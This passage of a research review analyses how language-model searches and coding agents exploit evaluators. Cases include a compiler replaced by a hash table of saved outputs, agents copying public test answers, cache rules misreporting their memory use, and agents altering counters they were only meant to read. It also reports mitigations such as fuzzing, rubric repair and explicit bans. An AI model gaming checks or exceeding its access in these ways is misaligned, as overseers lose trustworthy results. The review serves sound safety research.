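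Relying less on the scores helped. When the search chose unfinished solutions at random, with only a mild preference for high scores, it kept a workable one 11.2 percentage points more often on both unfamiliar levels. Yu and colleagues measured this at individual selection steps and did not report how many more problems the complete search would solve. They also did not test larger evaluators, which might make fewer mistakes.

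### Finding a planted bug in two queries

The false passes in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment were accidental. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) examines evaluators with bugs that a search can exploit repeatedly. These evaluators are meant for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program decides whether each output earns a reward. Ray deliberately wrote faulty evaluators for maths answers, structured commands that call software tools, and short programs. The maths evaluator accepted a response if its first number was right, regardless of its final answer.

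A search that used only the rewards found an exploit of the maths evaluator within two queries in 94 of 100 independent trials, and within four queries in all of them. For tool commands, it found an exploit within two queries in 98 trials. It never found an exploit in the stricter versions of these evaluators.

If each query had the same independent chance p of finding an exploit, 94 successes in 100 within two queries would imply (1 − p)² = 0.06, so p would be about 0.75. The chance of success within four queries would then be 99.6%, which fits the 100 successes Ray observed.

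This figure is a poor guide to real searches because the search drew from a fixed pool of response templates that Ray had designed to trigger such bugs. The value of p therefore depends mainly on how many of the templates work. If a language model wrote such a response once in 1,000 attempts, the search would need about 2,800 queries to reach the same 94% chance. The experiment shows that a search can find a bug using only the evaluator's feedback once it proposes suitable responses, but it doesn't measure how often a trained model would propose them.

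Ray also let two simple optimisers choose among templates over many rounds. Against the faulty maths evaluator, one of them reached an average reward of 97%, but only 15% of its responses were correct according to the stricter evaluator. Against the stricter evaluator, the reward and the share of correct responses were both 76%.

### Hardening an evaluator before optimisation

Developers can look for such bugs before starting a search. Ray's method is a form of fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs to find faults. The method sends the same responses to a lenient evaluator and a strict one, and a person inspects every case that only the lenient one accepts. Ray then added checks one at a time and counted how many wrong responses still passed.

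| Evaluator | Wrong responses accepted at first | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 100 of 120 | marked final answer: 28; no contradictory answers: 28; exact number: 0 |
| Tool commands | 437 of 500 | right tool: 374; right values: 187; no extra fields: 124; no duplicate fields: 62; nothing but the command: 0 |
| Programs | 55 of 100 | returned value instead of printed text: 26; hidden tests: 0 |

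A few checks removed most of the false passes. In maths, requiring a marked final answer removed 72 of the 100, while the check for contradictions removed none. The contradiction check may still be useful, because each count depends on which checks came before it and on which wrong responses Ray included. Similarly, the strict evaluators had zero false passes because they rejected every wrong response in this set, but a search may produce others.

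Stricter checks can also reject correct answers, as Ray warns. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that evaluators for maths benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers. However, when Ray compared two existing maths evaluators on 100 responses, 40 of them correct, neither rejected a correct response. The strict evaluator accepted only the 40 correct responses, while the lenient one also accepted ten incorrect ones. The strict evaluator could read fewer formats (76 of the responses, compared with 90 for the lenient one), so it might reject correct answers in a more varied set.

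Those ten responses also contained the right number but lacked the marked final answer that Ray required. Whether they should count as wrong depends on the format the task demands. A third evaluator, for tool commands, accepted none of 80 wrong responses, but it failed to read any of them. Ray therefore recommends that developers report an evaluator's false-pass rate together with how many responses it accepts and how many it can read.

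When a search can keep drawing outputs, rejecting a correct one does much less harm than accepting a wrong one. Suppose one output in 1,000 is correct, and a check passes 90% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones. Only 8% of accepted outputs are then correct. If an output must pass two such checks with independent errors, 89% of accepted outputs are correct, though the search needs about twelve times as many draws on average to accept one. More draws don't help if the checks reject every correct output the model can write, as a strict format rule might.

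*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) runs the same randomised checking procedure several times on a mathematical proof and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it. Each extra run can only add rejections, so the checker accepts fewer wrong proofs but also rejects more correct ones.

Using more checks helps much less if they all make the same mistakes. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies programming tasks in which the model that writes the tests works from a false premise about the task. The search chose among 64 candidate programs by their results on these tests. Adding more tests by the same model did little to stop the search from choosing a wrong program when a correct one was available, because the new tests relied on the same premise. Tests from an independent source would be more useful than more tests from the same one.

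### Repairing rubrics

Evaluators for essays or advice are harder to test because no program can check the answer. Developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks as passed or failed one by one. The reward is the share of criteria passed. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It gets full marks because the rubric covers only the name of the capital.

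Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training begins:

1. An attacking model writes a response that should pass every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. If the response gets full marks, a separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. If the judge confirms it, a repairing model revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

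The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without a change. Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often the better of two responses got the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. That average rose from 70.1% for the initial rubrics to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain came in the early rounds. The rubrics hardly grew longer, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark going from 4.4 to 4.7.

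Having the attacking model write an actual flawed response was important. The average reached 71.7% when the model only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to make them bad. A concrete response lets the system confirm that the old rubric misses the defect and the new one catches it.

Yang and colleagues then trained three language models with the repaired rubrics. These models did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other rubrics. This is indirect evidence of less exploitation, because the comparisons measured general quality rather than counting exploits. Part of the advantage remained after adjusting for length and formatting, two common ways to raise an automatic judge's scores.

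The main weakness is that a single language model serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer in each configuration. If it doesn't recognise a kind of error, it may neither use that error in an attack nor confirm it when it appears. The judge can also make mistakes, which then enter the rubric. Using a different model as the judge would reduce the risk of missing errors, though different models can also miss the same ones.

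The attacker may also be weaker than the optimiser that later uses the evaluator. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with three search methods in simulated rule systems with known flaws, giving each method the same number of attempts. In the systems based on real rules, reinforcement learning found 61% of the flaws, best-of-N 54%, an evolutionary search 53%, and repeated prompting with feedback 43%. In two other sets, with planted flaws, at least one search method found more than reinforcement learning did. An evaluator that withstands one kind of optimiser may therefore still fail against another, so developers should attack it with the method they plan to use as well as with methods that need less compute.

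## Experiments with coding agents that iterate on a score

A coding agent uses its scores more fully than resampling does. It reads each result, edits its program and tries again, often for dozens of steps, and it can usually open the files around the evaluator. Several groups have measured exploitation in such runs, but they count different things as exploits, so their reported rates range from zero to over 80%, in one case for the same model.

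### Kernels that are only faster on their own

Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI reprint an earlier experiment of theirs in an appendix to *SpecBench*. An agent had to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one operation of a neural network on a graphics processor. After every edit, the agent was shown how fast the kernel ran by itself. The private score, which it never saw, was the training speed of a whole neural network that used the kernel. The experiment also included ten contest problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark, with a limited set of public test cases and a full private set. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted every task three times, with 100 steps per attempt.

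The researchers labelled a kernel run as reward hacking if the new kernel beat the reference version in isolation but did not speed up training, or if the private evaluation failed. 78.5% of kernel runs met this definition. On the contest problems, a run counted as reward hacking if it improved on the public cases but not on the private set, and 44.1% of runs did so.

The rule compares two scores without accounting for how the agent raised the public one. Some edits are plainly exploits, such as switching off the gradient calculations that training needs, but a legitimate kernel can get the same label. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that doubles the operation's speed shortens training by only 1%, and ordinary variation in timing could hide that gain.

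In the kernel runs, the measured divergence between public and private results grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues describe this quantity as the percentage of reward hacking in the abstract, but in the body as the share of tasks with a public improvement minus the share with a private improvement. The two measures are equal only if every task that improves privately also improves publicly. If 70% of tasks improved only publicly and 10% only privately, the hacking rate would be 70% but the difference would be 60 points. The body's description seems more likely to be correct, because a hacking rate should have ended near the 78.5% reported for complete runs, unless the two figures cover different runs.

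The divergence more than doubled on either reading. Some growth was expected, because the number of tasks with a public improvement cannot fall as a search continues if it remembers its best public score. Private improvements did not keep pace, which is a weaker finding than training getting slower.

The growth was also much slower than it would be if every step had the same independent chance of causing a divergence. In that case, 26.4% after 10 steps would imply about 95% after 100. Differences between tasks would explain the slower rise, as they do for independent draws.

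Zhao and colleagues also tried a form of self-review they call retrospection. At certain steps, the model reviewed its past edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, later prompts included the warning. The tests and the score stayed the same.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernel runs labelled as hacks | Contest runs labelled as hacks |
|---|---|---|
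| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The 17-point drop when 15% of steps were reviewed may be partly luck, since reviewing 10% or 20% did not help and there is no obvious reason why 15% would. Reviewing each new best score is a more sensible policy, because that is when an exploit would first raise it. This policy gave the lowest exploitation rate on kernels but the highest on contest problems. The contest result is uncertain because there were only ten problems, but there is no sign that self-review works in general.

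A later experiment at the same company changed the agent's code instead. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another for eight days. The researchers kept the rewrites that did best on hidden evaluations, and did not use kernel tasks to choose them. They then tested three versions of the agent, all running the same language model, on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. The hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for a version from about halfway through and 32% for the final one. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed by hand over two years had a hacking rate of 39%.

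The drop from 55% to 32% amounts to nine combinations, so its size is uncertain. Srikanth and colleagues also don't know which rewrites caused it. In the final agent, every code-writing prompt includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the result. The agent also divides its effort among five general strategies, whereas the original always extended the highest-scoring program. Either change could plausibly reduce exploitation. Another new rule penalises suspiciously high scores, but in a replay of the benchmark runs it never changed which program the agent selected, so it can't have reduced exploitation by changing the final selection.

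### Hidden tests on larger programs

*SpecBench* tests agents on writing complete programs, whose reference versions range from a 1,500-line data parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. Each task has an average of 59 visible tests, which check features separately, and 93 hidden tests, most of which check features in combination. Across about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so differences in the gap between visible and hidden pass rates came mostly from the hidden tests.

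Zhao and colleagues tracked two measures of the gap at each step, the average of the middle half of runs and the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed. The average stayed above zero throughout the search for every agent. It was largest for OpenCode, an open-source agent, for most of the search. It started smaller for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code but clearly increased in later steps. The 90th percentile stayed high throughout and often rose.

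The rule for choosing which program to extend made some difference. The typical gap rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. No rule was best for every agent, though. Codex had its highest hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three rules.

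These step-by-step curves plot only the gap between visible and hidden scores, so they don't show whether hidden scores fell late in the search or just rose more slowly.

The gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length explained little of the variation between runs, with an R² of 0.21.

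Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which multiply faster than the features do. Sparser testing could also produce it. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long tasks average 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand. The agents' steps also had the same time limit on nearly every task, so the agents did less work per line on large programs. The experiment can't show how much each of these factors contributes.

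Missing tests don't fully explain the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, some as hard as the hidden ones, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. The extra tests seem to help only when the agent could already build the combination but had no reason to, and adding requirements to tightly connected code can widen the gap.

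#### The compiler that stored its answers

The C compiler task also produced the clearest deliberate exploit. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and saved the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" then identified each test program by a hash, a short code computed from the program's text, and printed the saved output. The table replaced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 43% of the hidden tests. The table passed none of them, so the search would have returned a better program if it had stopped before the replacement.

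Such cases were rare. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together, and from unusual inputs that the programs handled wrongly. The growth of the gap with search is therefore mainly evidence that the programs were incomplete, and is a poor measure of how often agents set out to cheat.

A program can do better on visible tests than on hidden ones even without any search against the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones. The compiler handled valid programs well but also accepted invalid ones, a fault that its own test suite had never checked for. The discussion of diagnostics below covers how far a hidden-test gap can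 count as proof of exploitation.

### Time to the first exploit

Chen and colleagues asked how many rounds of feedback pass before an agent first exploits the score, a question closer to the discovery formula. Their 13 agents worked on 34 machine-learning tasks, three times each, for up to 30 rounds. The public test's answers were in the agent's workspace, so it only had to decide to use them and didn't need to discover a subtle flaw. A language model judged each round, and a later section discusses its reliability.

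Every task had at least one exploitative run, and 12 of the 13 agents exploited at least once. The abstract and the results give a total of 403 exploitative runs, but the conclusion gives 462. The rates for each model family fit the lower number. OpenAI's four GPT agents exploited in 61.0% of 408 runs and Anthropic's five Claude agents in 27.3% of 510, for a total of 388 exploitative runs. That leaves 15 of the 403 for the three Llama models and DeepSeek R1, which Chen and colleagues say rarely exploited. If the total were 462, those four models would have exploited in 74 runs, or 18% of their runs.

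The families also exploited in different ways. GPT agents copied the public answers into their predictions in 94.1% of their exploitative rounds, while Claude agents more often trained a model on those answers (70.8% of rounds). So few of the exploitative GPT runs reached the round limit because copying gives a perfect public score at once, and the simulated user stopped a run as soon as the score was perfect.

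Estimating how the risk of exploitation changes over time is complicated by runs that reach a perfect score honestly and stop, because nobody can know whether they would have exploited the score later. Runs that stop after an exploit don't cause this problem, because their first exploit has already happened. The proper calculation, which statisticians call survival analysis, divides the number of first exploits in each round by the number of runs that are still going and haven't exploited yet. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 10 exploit the score in round 1 and 20 finish honestly. If 7 of the remaining 70 exploit it in round 2, the risk is 10% in both rounds, although only 7% of the original runs had their first exploit in round 2.

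The table uses the published figures to roughly estimate what constant risk per round would produce the observed share of exploitative runs over 30 rounds, and when the first exploit would then occur. The estimates don't account for runs that ended early without an exploit.

| | GPT agents | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an exploit | 61.0% | 27.3% |
| Constant risk per round that gives this share | 3.1% | 1.1% |
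| First exploit at that risk: mean / median round | 13.2 / 12 | 14.7 / 14 |
| First exploit observed: mean / median round | 10.2 / 7 | 12.0 / 10 |

In both families, exploits came earlier than a constant risk would imply. This could mean that an agent's risk of exploiting is highest in the early rounds, but a mixture of agents and tasks with very different risks would produce the same pattern. The GPT agents certainly differed, since GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs and the published averages imply that GPT-5.2 did so in only about 15%. A family's average risk per round is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for most of its agents.

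Once an agent finds an exploit, it can also keep using it in later attempts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and used a program to detect whenever an agent took one. In one experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. They often needed several games to find and use the file, but after that they almost always used it.

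Roth and colleagues call hacking addictive for this reason, but the pattern doesn't prove that the first exploit caused the later ones, because runs with one exploit are disproportionately those in which the agent was likely to exploit from the start. Memory is a simpler mechanism, since an agent that already knows where the file is can skip the search for it. The agent then uses search budget to find the exploit only once, and every later query can benefit from it.

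### Pressure from the user

In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, the simulated user insisted on a clear improvement after every round. They varied the user's tone in a smaller test with four agents and three tasks, or 12 runs per setting.

| Tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Mean round of first exploit | Private performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
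| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Insistent | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

Changing the tone from friendly to insistent brought the first exploit forward by almost 16 rounds on average. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there were so few runs, and the mean depends on the value assigned to runs that never exploit. Still, a difference as large as 3 against 9 would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The apparent recovery under abuse (9 against 5) could easily be due to chance.

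Private performance, measured by ranking the agents' hidden scores within each task, was far better under the friendly tone. One likely reason is that an agent copying the answers in round 4 gets a perfect score and stops, so it never uses the remaining 26 rounds to improve its model.

Pressure hardly changed the share of runs with an exploit in Roth and colleagues' games. They told some agents simply to win, others that they would be punished for losing, and others that they would be replaced. Claude and Gemini models exploited slightly less under the stronger threats. Each run was a single game with one opening prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues repeated their demands after every score. Repeated dissatisfaction may encourage exploitation more than high stakes do, though neither experiment tested this directly.

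Difficulty had a more consistent effect. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and made two puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling more. Most models took the shortcuts more often as the games got harder. An agent that can win honestly has less to gain from the hidden file, which fits the earlier point that an exploit ranks first only when honest attempts score lower.

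### Telling agents not to exploit the score

A direct instruction was the most effective measure that Chen and colleagues tried. In the smaller test, all 12 runs with their default prompt contained an exploit. When they asked the agent to treat the public answers as held-out test data, 9 of 12 runs contained one. When they explicitly forbade using those answers for training, tuning or prediction, only 1 of 12 did (8.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 38%). The true rate could therefore be several times higher, but the drop from 100% is far too large to be chance.

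In one pair of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to convert Russian text into its spoken form. Without the ban, it copied the public answers and scored 100% publicly and 97% privately. With the ban, it proposed the same shortcut but abandoned it after rereading the instruction, and scored 97% on both. The softer wording did not always prevent copying. On a task about old Japanese handwriting, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged that it should not train on the answers but still copied them into its submission, and scored 1% privately.

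Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *BAITBENCH*. Their agents built predictive models from three kinds of synthetic data and tried to raise a public score until their time ran out. In one task, each measurement came from a source, such as a user or a device, that added a fixed offset to the value to be predicted. The training data and the public test shared the same sources, so an agent could look up a source's past values. This worked very well on the public test but failed on hidden data from new sources. Across all tasks and seven agents, judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A rule that warned against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

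The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both experiments included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In *BAITBENCH*, the warning lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but Sonnet's only from 73.9% to 65.0% and Opus's from 78.9% to 73.3%.

The baselines were different, though. Prasad and colleagues told every agent, with or without the extra rule, not to use the public test answers. Their baseline is therefore roughly the condition in which Chen and colleagues' instruction succeeded, and their comparison measures the effect of adding a warning about shortcuts in the data. That warning is harder to follow than a ban on reading a certain column, which an agent can easily check in its own code. The agent has to judge whether a pattern will hold for new sources, and averaging a device's past values is normal when the future data will come from the same devices.

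Six of the seven agents seemed aware of the shortcut in at least 88% of their runs that both judges classified as hacking. Agents that noticed the shortcut did not necessarily think it was wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% but still submitted the result.

Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. With the assessments, 40 of 71 runs were hacks, compared with 35 of 63 without them. Retrospection also had disappointing results. Both methods ask the agent for an opinion while it continues to work towards the same score.

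Roth and colleagues found an intermediate effect. Their agents exploited less when told to follow the rules, and even less when told that hacking was forbidden, but the rate never reached zero. Together, the experiments suggest that instructions work best when they name the forbidden action as precisely as possible. Even a small remaining rate matters in a long search. If an instruction cut the risk to 0.3% per round, and rounds were independent, about 9% of runs would still contain an exploit after 30 rounds, and about 95% would after 1,000.

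### Do stronger agents exploit more?

The two largest experiments appear to contradict each other on whether more capable models exploit the evaluator more. Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Chen and colleagues found that agents with better private scores exploited the evaluator more often. Across their 13 agents, the rank correlation between private score and exploitation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

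Both correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The 13 agents come from four families, and the older Llama models both performed worse and exploited less, so part of the correlation reflects differences between companies and generations. Within the GPT family, the pattern was reversed after thirty rounds. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex exploited most often, but their private scores ranked below the family's average. Chen and colleagues explain that many of these runs stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score, so the agents had little chance to improve their models. MMLU is also a crude measure of programming ability.

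The experiments measure different things, which explains most of the apparent contradiction. The gap in *SpecBench* comes mainly from incomplete programs, and stronger models write more complete ones. Chen and colleagues measured whether an agent uses exposed answers, which takes enough skill to notice them and write working code around them. A stronger model can therefore have a smaller gap in *SpecBench* and still use exposed answers more often.

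Suppose a weak model exploits the tests in 1% of runs and a strong one in 5%, and every exploit produces a gap of 97 points. If the weak model's honest programs have an average gap of 40 points and the strong model's 20, the overall averages are about 41 and 24. The lower average makes the strong model look much better, although it exploits the tests five times as often. Deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*, so its averages could easily hide a similar difference in how often models exploit the tests.

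In the earlier kernel experiment, too, a higher hacking rate did not mean a larger gap between public and private gains. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate, at 84.0%, but the smallest average gap. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate, 70.5%, and the largest gap.

### The effect of training

Capability may also be a proxy for reinforcement learning, which developers have used intensively to train many of the strongest agents. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks such as processing data and searching server logs. The working folders contained shortcuts like those often found in real evaluations. In one task, the agent had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found a grading program file that already listed the records and copied them using two commands.

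The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training. V3's later training relied mostly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning from the start. Exploits occurred in 0.6% of V3's evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% of R1-Zero's (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four groups of tasks. Thaman points out that the models differ in everything after the initial training, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference.

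Differences this large can outweigh large differences in budget, so a budget that is fairly safe with one model could be risky with a related one. Thaman's rates combine single steps with longer chains of tasks, but suppose for simplicity that each rate is the chance of an exploit at each step and that steps are independent. Then 4% of V3's seven-step runs and 65% of R1-Zero's would contain at least one exploit. The chance of at least one exploit would pass 50% after 5 steps for R1-Zero and after about 115 for V3.

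General ability doesn't account for these differences. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed the most tasks, at 88.5% and 87.9%, but Opus never exploited the evaluator on the standard tasks, while o3 did so in 11.8% of evaluations. Within each of the four companies, the model that relied more on reinforcement learning for its reasoning had the higher exploitation rate, although the models also differ in many other ways.

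Longer chains of tasks generally led to more exploitation. The rate was low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses hidden data. If so, the jump depends more on the kind of step than on the number of steps before it, and a smooth curve fitted to the shorter chains would not have predicted it.

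Making the tasks harder to solve honestly, while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, raised the rate at which each of the 13 models took them. V3 went from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. Opus 4.5 went from zero to 1.2%, a change too small to be sure of by itself. The same model had a hacking rate of 84.0% on Weco's kernels, but that label required only that a faster kernel fail to speed up training, whereas Thaman's monitor checked for specific acts, such as reading the grader's files or altering its code.

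## Reports from search systems in research use

Researchers designed the experiments above to count exploits. People who run a search because they want its result, such as a faster algorithm or a new mathematical object, usually report exploits only as problems they had to fix. Their reports show which exploits occur when nobody has planted a shortcut, but seldom how often.

### The AlphaEvolve loop

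Several of these reports concern AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, or searches modelled on it. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and improves it by repeating three steps:

1. A language model receives some of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions of them.
2. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs each new program and gives it a score.
3. The higher-scoring programs become the starting material for the next round.

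Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). Many of these problems involve finding an object with an extreme property, such as the smallest set that contains a line in every direction. In the standard setup, each evolving program searches for the object within a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, rather than constructing it directly. The program's score is that of the best object it finds.

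This makes the query budget hard to count. One call to the language model can produce a program that tries millions of objects. A run of 1,000 such programs could calculate the objective a billion times but log only 1,000 evaluations. A single program could therefore find an exploit that occurs in only one object in a million. Each new program also starts from the highest-scoring object so far, even if that object is an exploit.

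### Flaws that the searches exploited

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem setup instead of real solutions. One kind of loophole arose when the evaluator tested only separate points for a condition that had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative.

Suppose an evaluator checks whether a function is positive by testing it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000πx) equals 1 at every one of these points and −1 halfway between them. Extra points would catch this function, but the search could then find another that dips between the new points. Limiting the slope makes the check safer. If the slope never exceeds L and the points are h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below the lower of two neighbouring values. Values above Lh/2 at every point therefore prove that the function is positive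 throughout. For the cosine, Lh/2 is about 3.1, so its values of 1 would fail the check.

Other loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models used in the setup. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that evaluators need careful design. They name these types of exploit but don't report how common they were.

The researchers also checked some results with methods that the search could not influence. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the size of certain sets that contain a line in every direction, and the researchers compared it with the actual sizes in several cases. For one result, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer can verify. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. A formal proof is much harder to exploit than a numerical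 score, but AlphaProof could produce one here only because the argument was fairly elementary.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts for testing safeguards against misuse. Their evaluator treated a missing response as a success, so some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers mitigated this by counting missing responses as failures. They found that surprising failures of this sort were common.

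An evaluator can also rely on figures that the candidate program reports about itself. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) describes a search for rules that decide what a computer's cache should delete when it is full. The search ran an AlphaEvolve-style loop for fifty iterations and scored each rule in a simulator. Several rules, including the best one, reported 16 bytes of bookkeeping data per stored object but used up to 40. The simulator used the reported figure to decide whether another object would fit, so the cache held more objects than it had room for. This raised its hit rate, the share of requests it could serve.

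Such a rule gains more when the objects are smaller. With 24 unreported bytes per object, a cache would hold about 0.6% too many 4,096-byte objects, or 21% too many 100-byte objects. A language model could easily write the wrong figure by accident, but the search favours the rule whether or not the error is accidental.

Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the rules by hand. The best corrected rule improved on FIFO, which deletes the oldest object, by 1.2% to 13.66% across ten workloads, comparable to several rules designed by people. The search had therefore made real progress as well as inflating its scores, and discarding every rule with the false figure would have lost that progress.

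They also ran a coding agent ten times, each time letting it edit the simulator's code until it reached a spending limit. Four of the ten resulting rules changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Few such reports give a rate, but with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for this one is about 12% to 74%. The rate also measures rule-breaking, which doesn't necessarily raise the score. One rule had a memory error that never showed up in testing.

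Restricting what the language model can write prevents such faults, but it can also prevent improvement. In one version, a standard rule selected eight objects, and the model's code only chose which of them to delete. None of the evolved rules misreported anything. When the standard rule was to delete the least recently used object, the best evolved rule improved on FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, hardly more than the 0.04% to 7.53% that the standard rule achieved alone.

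Their own system, Vulcan, allows more freedom. The model writes the function that ranks the objects and can request statistics such as moving averages, but trusted code does all the bookkeeping, so a rule can't misreport its memory use. For some workloads, Vulcan still found rules that cut cache misses by up to half compared with existing rules. Its design prevents a class of exploits without anyone having to find each one, though a rule could still overfit the workloads used to score it.

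### Gains from noise

Kramár and colleagues mainly used AlphaEvolve to look for better probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A single large run generated about 2,500 designs and scored them by their error on validation data. The run closed about half of the gap in test error between the original design and the best possible probe, but the test results improved less than the validation scores suggested.

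The researchers blame noise in the scores. A design's error varies with the random numbers that start its training, and they believe a large drop in error early in the search came mostly from lucky training runs. The normal-noise model described earlier also predicts that false progress comes early. If all 2,500 designs were equally good, the first 100 would produce about 70% of it.

Improvements from later in the search carried over to the test set to some extent. The original design had a test error of 3.53%, a design from fairly early in the run had 2.87%, and one from the very end had 2.53%. For these comparisons, the researchers trained each design 100 times and chose the version with the lowest validation error, so one lucky training run during the search can't explain the differences. The margins of error are wide, but there is no sign that the last part of the search was wasted.

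Noise could explain why test results lagged behind, but so could the test data, which deliberately included kinds of input that didn't count toward the search's score, such as known jailbreaks. A design could have really improved on the validation tasks and gained less on these inputs. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes, and repeated measurements would reduce only the noise.

Kramár and colleagues reduced the noise by training each design several times. Training each one four times would halve the noise, but the same computing power would cover only a quarter as many designs. To see whether the tradeoff was worthwhile, they simulated a simplified search in which each program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error.

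Late in the run, the best programs also began to contain strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers think these probably came from a prompt that asked the model for crazy ideas, so they are not necessarily a sign that the search had stopped doing useful work.

### An audit of attempts to reach hidden data

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides much better information about how often exploits do not occur. The system runs three agents in parallel, and each tests programs on examples of its own before submitting them for an official score. The agents worked on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines. They knew how the evaluator generated its test cases but could not see the cases.

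The researchers compared this system with a version that couldn't run its own tests and with OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve. They ran each of the three systems five times with each of three language models on both tasks, for a total of 90 runs. Each system submitted 90 programs per run, except OpenEvolve, which submitted up to 180. The researchers then searched the recorded code, outputs and model reasoning for signs of improper access, and reviewed every suspicious item by hand.

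Agents did not obtain the hidden test cases in any run. They tried three times to reconstruct them and failed each time. In one run the agent claimed to have succeeded, but only 1.1% of its item sizes matched the hidden ones. There were 81 possible sizes, so random guesses would match about 1.2% of the time.

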